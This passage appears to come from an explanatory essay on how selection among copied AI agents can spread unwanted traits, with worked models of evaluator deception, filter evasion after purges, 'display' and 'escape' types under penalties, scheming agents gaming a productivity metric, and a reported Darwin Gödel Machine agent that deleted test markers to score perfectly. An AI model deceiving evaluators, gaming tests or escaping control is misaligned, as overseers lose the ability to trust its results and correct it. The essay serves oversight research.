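Checks on individual agents can miss selection altogether. Suppose 10 of the company's 100 agents get 5% of their tasks wrong, perhaps because they skip a final review, and the other 90 get 1% wrong. All agents are copied exactly, but skipping the review saves time, so an agent in the first group leaves 1.5 times as many copies as one in the second.

| Monthly rounds | Share of agents that err 5% of the time | Average error rate |
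|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 46% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 87% | 4.5% |

The average error rate more than triples even though no agent has changed. If the company accepts any agent with an error rate of up to 5%, all of them pass in every round. Comparing each agent with its parent wouldn't reveal the increase either.

A limit on the pool's average would reveal the problem sooner. The pool exceeds a 2% limit once the first group makes up more than a quarter of it. The group's odds must rise from 1/9 to 1/3, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 2.7 rounds, so the pool crosses the limit in the third round. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, derives a general formula for when a population crosses such a limit while every variant's own rate stays fixed.

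The company could also tighten the limit for individual agents, but small tests cannot enforce it. An agent that makes mistakes on 5% of tasks has a 36% chance of completing 20 test tasks without one. Even if the company gives each agent 100 tasks and allows two mistakes, about 12% of the error-prone agents will pass and about 8% of the others will fail. Pooling the results is more informative. If each of the 100 agents does 20 tasks, the company should expect about 28 mistakes at the start and 57 after five rounds, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

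### What removal leaves behind

If the company finds an unwanted trait, it may try to delete every agent that has it. Suppose 60 agents make large requests, and the company filters for a phrase that appears in 54 of their prompts. The other six prompts ask for the same hours in different words. After the deletions, 46 agents remain, and six of them (13%) make large requests.

The company then refills the pool under its old retention rule, which still favours large requests by seven copies to three. Their share rises to 26% after one round, 45% after two and 66% after three. Large requests are now more common than before the purge, and the filter no longer detects any of them. None of the agents tried to avoid the filter. The six that survived happened to use other words, and their copies inherited those words.

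Bacteria show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Ross-Gillespie and Kümmerli (2014), in *‘Evolution-Proofing’ Antibacterials*, write that reports of resistant infections soon followed the launch of each new antibiotic. Mutants arise regularly in large bacterial populations, and those that can survive the drug multiply with less competition. Many infectious strains now resist several drugs.

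*Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* describes tests on *E. coli* strains from four populations that had evolved in the laboratory for 50,000 generations without antibiotics. The strains were mostly more sensitive to the drugs than their common ancestor. When the researchers exposed them to antibiotics, some were less able than the ancestor to evolve resistance. So although exposure favours resistance, how much resistance evolves depends on which variants a strain can produce. Resistance also doesn't always fade when treatment stops, because later mutations can compensate for its side effects.

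Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this reasoning to AI systems that can evolve. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that imperfect containment undermines itself because it selects most strongly for ways around it. They therefore want control over the copying of AI systems to be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete".

Boudry accepts that feral AI systems would be very hard to eradicate for this reason, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people wrote most of the improvements to computer viruses, while AI systems that revise their own copies could improve them without people.

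Incomplete removal can still be useful. In the company's pool, the purge keeps large requests below their old level for two rounds, which gives the company time to change the retention rule. If large and small requests then lead to equal numbers of copies, the share of large requests stays at about 13%. Removal backfires when the survivors can multiply and the conditions that favoured the trait remain. The company can achieve complete control more easily than most, because its own script makes every copy. Nobody has that control over models that anyone can download.

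### When fooling the evaluator leads to more copies

Any retention rule needs some way of judging components, and a trait that misleads the judge can spread for that reason alone. Harris proves a result of this kind in his model of AI systems that design their successors. He splits each program's fitness into two contributions:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

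Harris shows that, under certain conditions, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both converge to the highest values that any program in the tree can reach. Suppose capability can contribute at most 2 and deception at most 0.5. Only a program that is both fully capable and fully deceptive can then reach the maximum fitness of 2.5. An equally capable program that deceives nobody has a fitness of 2. If 1 program in 1,000 is the deceptive kind, the rest are the honest kind, and all copies are exact, the deceptive kind makes up half of the population after about 31 rounds. As elsewhere in the model, no program has to intend this outcome.

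The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. Without the second assumption, a population could lose its best designs. The proof also assumes that programs pass on capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors.

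Harris suggests allocating copies by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than human judgement. A program would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. For the company, this would mean counting tasks that pass an automatic check instead of tasks that agents report as finished.

As Harris acknowledges, programs could still exploit flaws in the automatic check. Lo and Zhao cite an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-modifying coding agents. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented tool use, instead of fixing the fault. An objective test removes one reason for deception to spread, but it has to measure the right thing.

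Boudry doubts that deception increases fitness at present, because AI companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases. In Harris's terms, detected deception would then reduce fitness. That is a good reason to invest in detection, but deception that nobody notices would not carry this penalty. Harris's model cannot show whether deception would increase fitness overall, because its programs do not react to what people do and its evaluators never improve.

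### Faster progress towards the wrong target

A company that sees its agents scoring badly may let them try more variants of their prompts. Lo and Zhao show why this can make things worse. In their model of adaptation, the best behaviour is to choose an action as often as it succeeds. They then suppose that the evaluator has the wrong success rate. For instance, the action succeeds 60% of the time, but the evaluator picks whichever variant comes closest to choosing it 50% of the time.

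Agents that start at 40% then move towards 50%. With the learning and search settings of Lo and Zhao's main example, the loss that the evaluator measures halves in less than one generation, even if each agent generates only one variant at a time, and it halves faster if they generate more. The true loss never disappears, because the agents settle at 50% instead of 60%, and the company would not be able to see this error from their scores.

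Natural selection can correct the population in the end, if a few individuals already choose the action 60% of the time. Their lineage slowly outgrows the others because its success depends on real results and not on the evaluator. Lo and Zhao derive the long-run rate at which the population's true loss shrinks. If p is how often the action really succeeds and q is the evaluator's target, then:

rate of correction = 2 × [p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))]

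With p at 0.6 and q at 0.5, the rate is 0.04, so the loss halves about every 17 generations. If the evaluator's target is 0.58, halving takes about 420 generations. A smaller error does less harm in each generation, but selection takes far longer to correct it.

The company cannot count on this correction. If the same faulty score decides both which variants an agent keeps and which agents the company copies, nothing favours the lineage that behaves correctly. The company would need a separate measure of real results, such as a sample of finished work that customers inspect. Lo and Zhao recommend this kind of independent evaluation, and the power to reject unsafe changes, before developers keep AI-generated improvements.

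### Restrictions that favour real compliance

Stronger penalties can also have the wrong effect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in which people restrict the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-directed, meaning systems that use all their resources for their own replication. Each system inherits one of four types. Compliant systems give up some of their own replication to benefit people, and self-directed systems do not. "Display" systems are self-directed but spend resources on looking compliant, and "escape" systems spend resources on replicating outside human control.

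Let π be the penalty, the fraction of its copies that a system loses if evaluators judge it self-directed. Let ε be the probability that they misjudge a system, c the cost of real compliance, and d and e the costs of display and escape. Relative to a system with no costs or penalties, the four types grow by these factors:

self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π

compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)

display: 1 − d

escape: 1 − e

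Compliance costs 10% in Lo and Zhao's example, display 15% and escape 20%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. The type with the highest factor takes over:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Type that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

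Compliant systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-directed systems do better. Above it, compliant systems lose too much through mistaken judgements, while display systems avoid the penalty altogether.

The formulas also indicate that accurate evaluation matters more than severe penalties. If evaluators misjudge one system in 20 and the costs stay the same, any penalty above 11% favours compliance, including the maximum. If they misjudge three in ten, no penalty does. The company might therefore do better to spend money on checking its agents' work than on harsher penalties.

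Even a well-chosen penalty may have no lasting effect. If compliance lowers a system's fitness by 5% and people help all systems equally once the penalty ends, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls every round. After 50 rounds, which Lo and Zhao treat as one human generation in an example, it is about 8% of its former value.

Beneficial behaviour can last without restrictions only if it keeps giving an advantage to the systems that show it. In the model, this can happen when all the copies of a system are vulnerable to the same failure, and people then restore the systems that have benefited them. Compliance acts as insurance against that failure. The advantage disappears if people cannot tell which systems deserve help, or if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because everyone shares the benefits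 of compliant AI while only some do the work of checking.

Selection may also favour some beneficial behaviour, but too little for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case 1,000 times, with the same starting conditions but failures at different times. Within ten human generations, beneficial behaviour reached the level needed for lasting human growth in 52% of the simulations. This percentage illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast, because the model reduces an AI system's behaviour to a few inherited types and leaves out most of what companies and governments might do.

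### Treating selection as a scheming agent

Suppose selection alone raised the average request from 10 hours to 14, but the company suspects the agents of plotting. It deletes the agent with the largest request, questions the others about their motives, and announces that it will delete any agent caught seeking power. It doesn't change the retention rule, so requests keep rising.

If the pool handles 5,000 tasks a month and the average request grows by another half hour each month, a three-month delay for investigation adds 15,000 processor-hours. The company may also lose useful agents and put off work it could safely have given them.

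Questioning the agents is unlikely to correct the mistake, because an agent that truthfully denies wanting to be copied gives the same answer as one that hides its aim. A company that treats every denial as evidence of concealment will never learn from the answers that there was no plot.

Some measures could work for reasons the company misunderstands. If the company deletes the ten agents with the largest requests every month, it changes the retention rule in practice, and the average request may well fall. The company could then conclude that it had removed the schemers. If it went back to keeping the most productive agents, the trend would return.

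### Treating an agent as mere selection

Suppose a few agents have worked out that the company copies its most productive agents, and have raised their requests to be copied. The company assumes that selection is the only cause and starts ranking agents by finished tasks per processor-hour.

The schemers keep their goal and change only their method. They ask for fewer hours, choose short tasks, and pass long ones to other agents. The average request falls back to 10 hours, so the company considers the problem solved. But long tasks begin to pile up, and the agents that take them become more likely to be deleted. The schemers may multiply faster than before.

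The harm from this mistake depends on the agents' goals. If they raised their requests only to finish their tasks, it does little harm, though the company could have got a quicker result by telling them what each hour costs. If their goal is to be copied, they may resist any later measure that makes copying less likely, including those unrelated to computing power. A coordinator with a hidden goal would be worse still, because it would keep assigning everyone's work.

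In both cases, an improvement in the average could convince the company that its diagnosis was right. The harm is easier to notice and limit when the company mistakes selection for scheming, because it mostly wastes money and can see that requests continue to rise. The opposite mistake can leave a capable agent free to pursue its goal while the measurements look good.

This difference justifies some precautions even when scheming seems unlikely. Suppose an investigation costs $10,000 and would reliably stop an agent that would otherwise cause $1 million of damage. The investigation is worth its cost if the probability of such an agent is above 1%. If it would catch the agent only half the time, the threshold rises to 2%. Closing the pool would cost $300,000, so it would require a probability of at least 30% even if it prevented all the damage.

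Müller and colleagues take a stricter view of threats to society. They argue that when experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration on the environment. But the principle, as they quote it, concerns "cost-effective measures", so it still requires comparing what different measures cost and prevent. It is a better argument for early and fairly cheap precautions than for treating every rise in an average as a conspiracy.

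### What to do before the cause is known

While the cause is uncertain, the company should prefer measures that limit harm under several explanations and that it can reverse:

- **Save every agent before changing anything.** The company should keep prompts, notes and lineage records, including those of agents that it has deleted. A purge without saved copies could destroy the evidence it needs.
- **Cap the computing power.** A limit on each agent's monthly total keeps costs down whatever is driving the requests. A limit per task is weaker, because it favours agents that split one task into several.
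- **Pause copying, or reduce it.** A pause stops selection, copying bias and drift, and it leaves the data-centre manager with no list to amend. It does not stop an agent that already has a goal.
- **Restrict access.** Agents and the coordinator should not receive new permissions, and nobody should be able to change the monthly list without a second person's approval.
- **Check results independently.** Someone who does not benefit from a high score should inspect a random sample of finished tasks.

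Two of the conditions Rana and Singh propose for releasing AI agents would also help here: independent logs of high-risk tool use, and shutdown tests that developers specify in advance and run under unfamiliar conditions. The logs would record what an agent did even if its own account was wrong. The tests would show whether the company could still stop its agents if the rise turned out to have a more serious cause.

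Drastic retraining, mass deletion and public warnings can usually wait. Each changes the agents before the company knows why they behave as they do, and if any agents want copies, a warning may teach them which behaviour to avoid. If the extra requests are merely expensive, the company should introduce one measure at a time and compare the pool with an unchanged copy. If the requests put other work at risk, it should apply the cap, the pause and the access limits together, even though it will learn less about which of them mattered.
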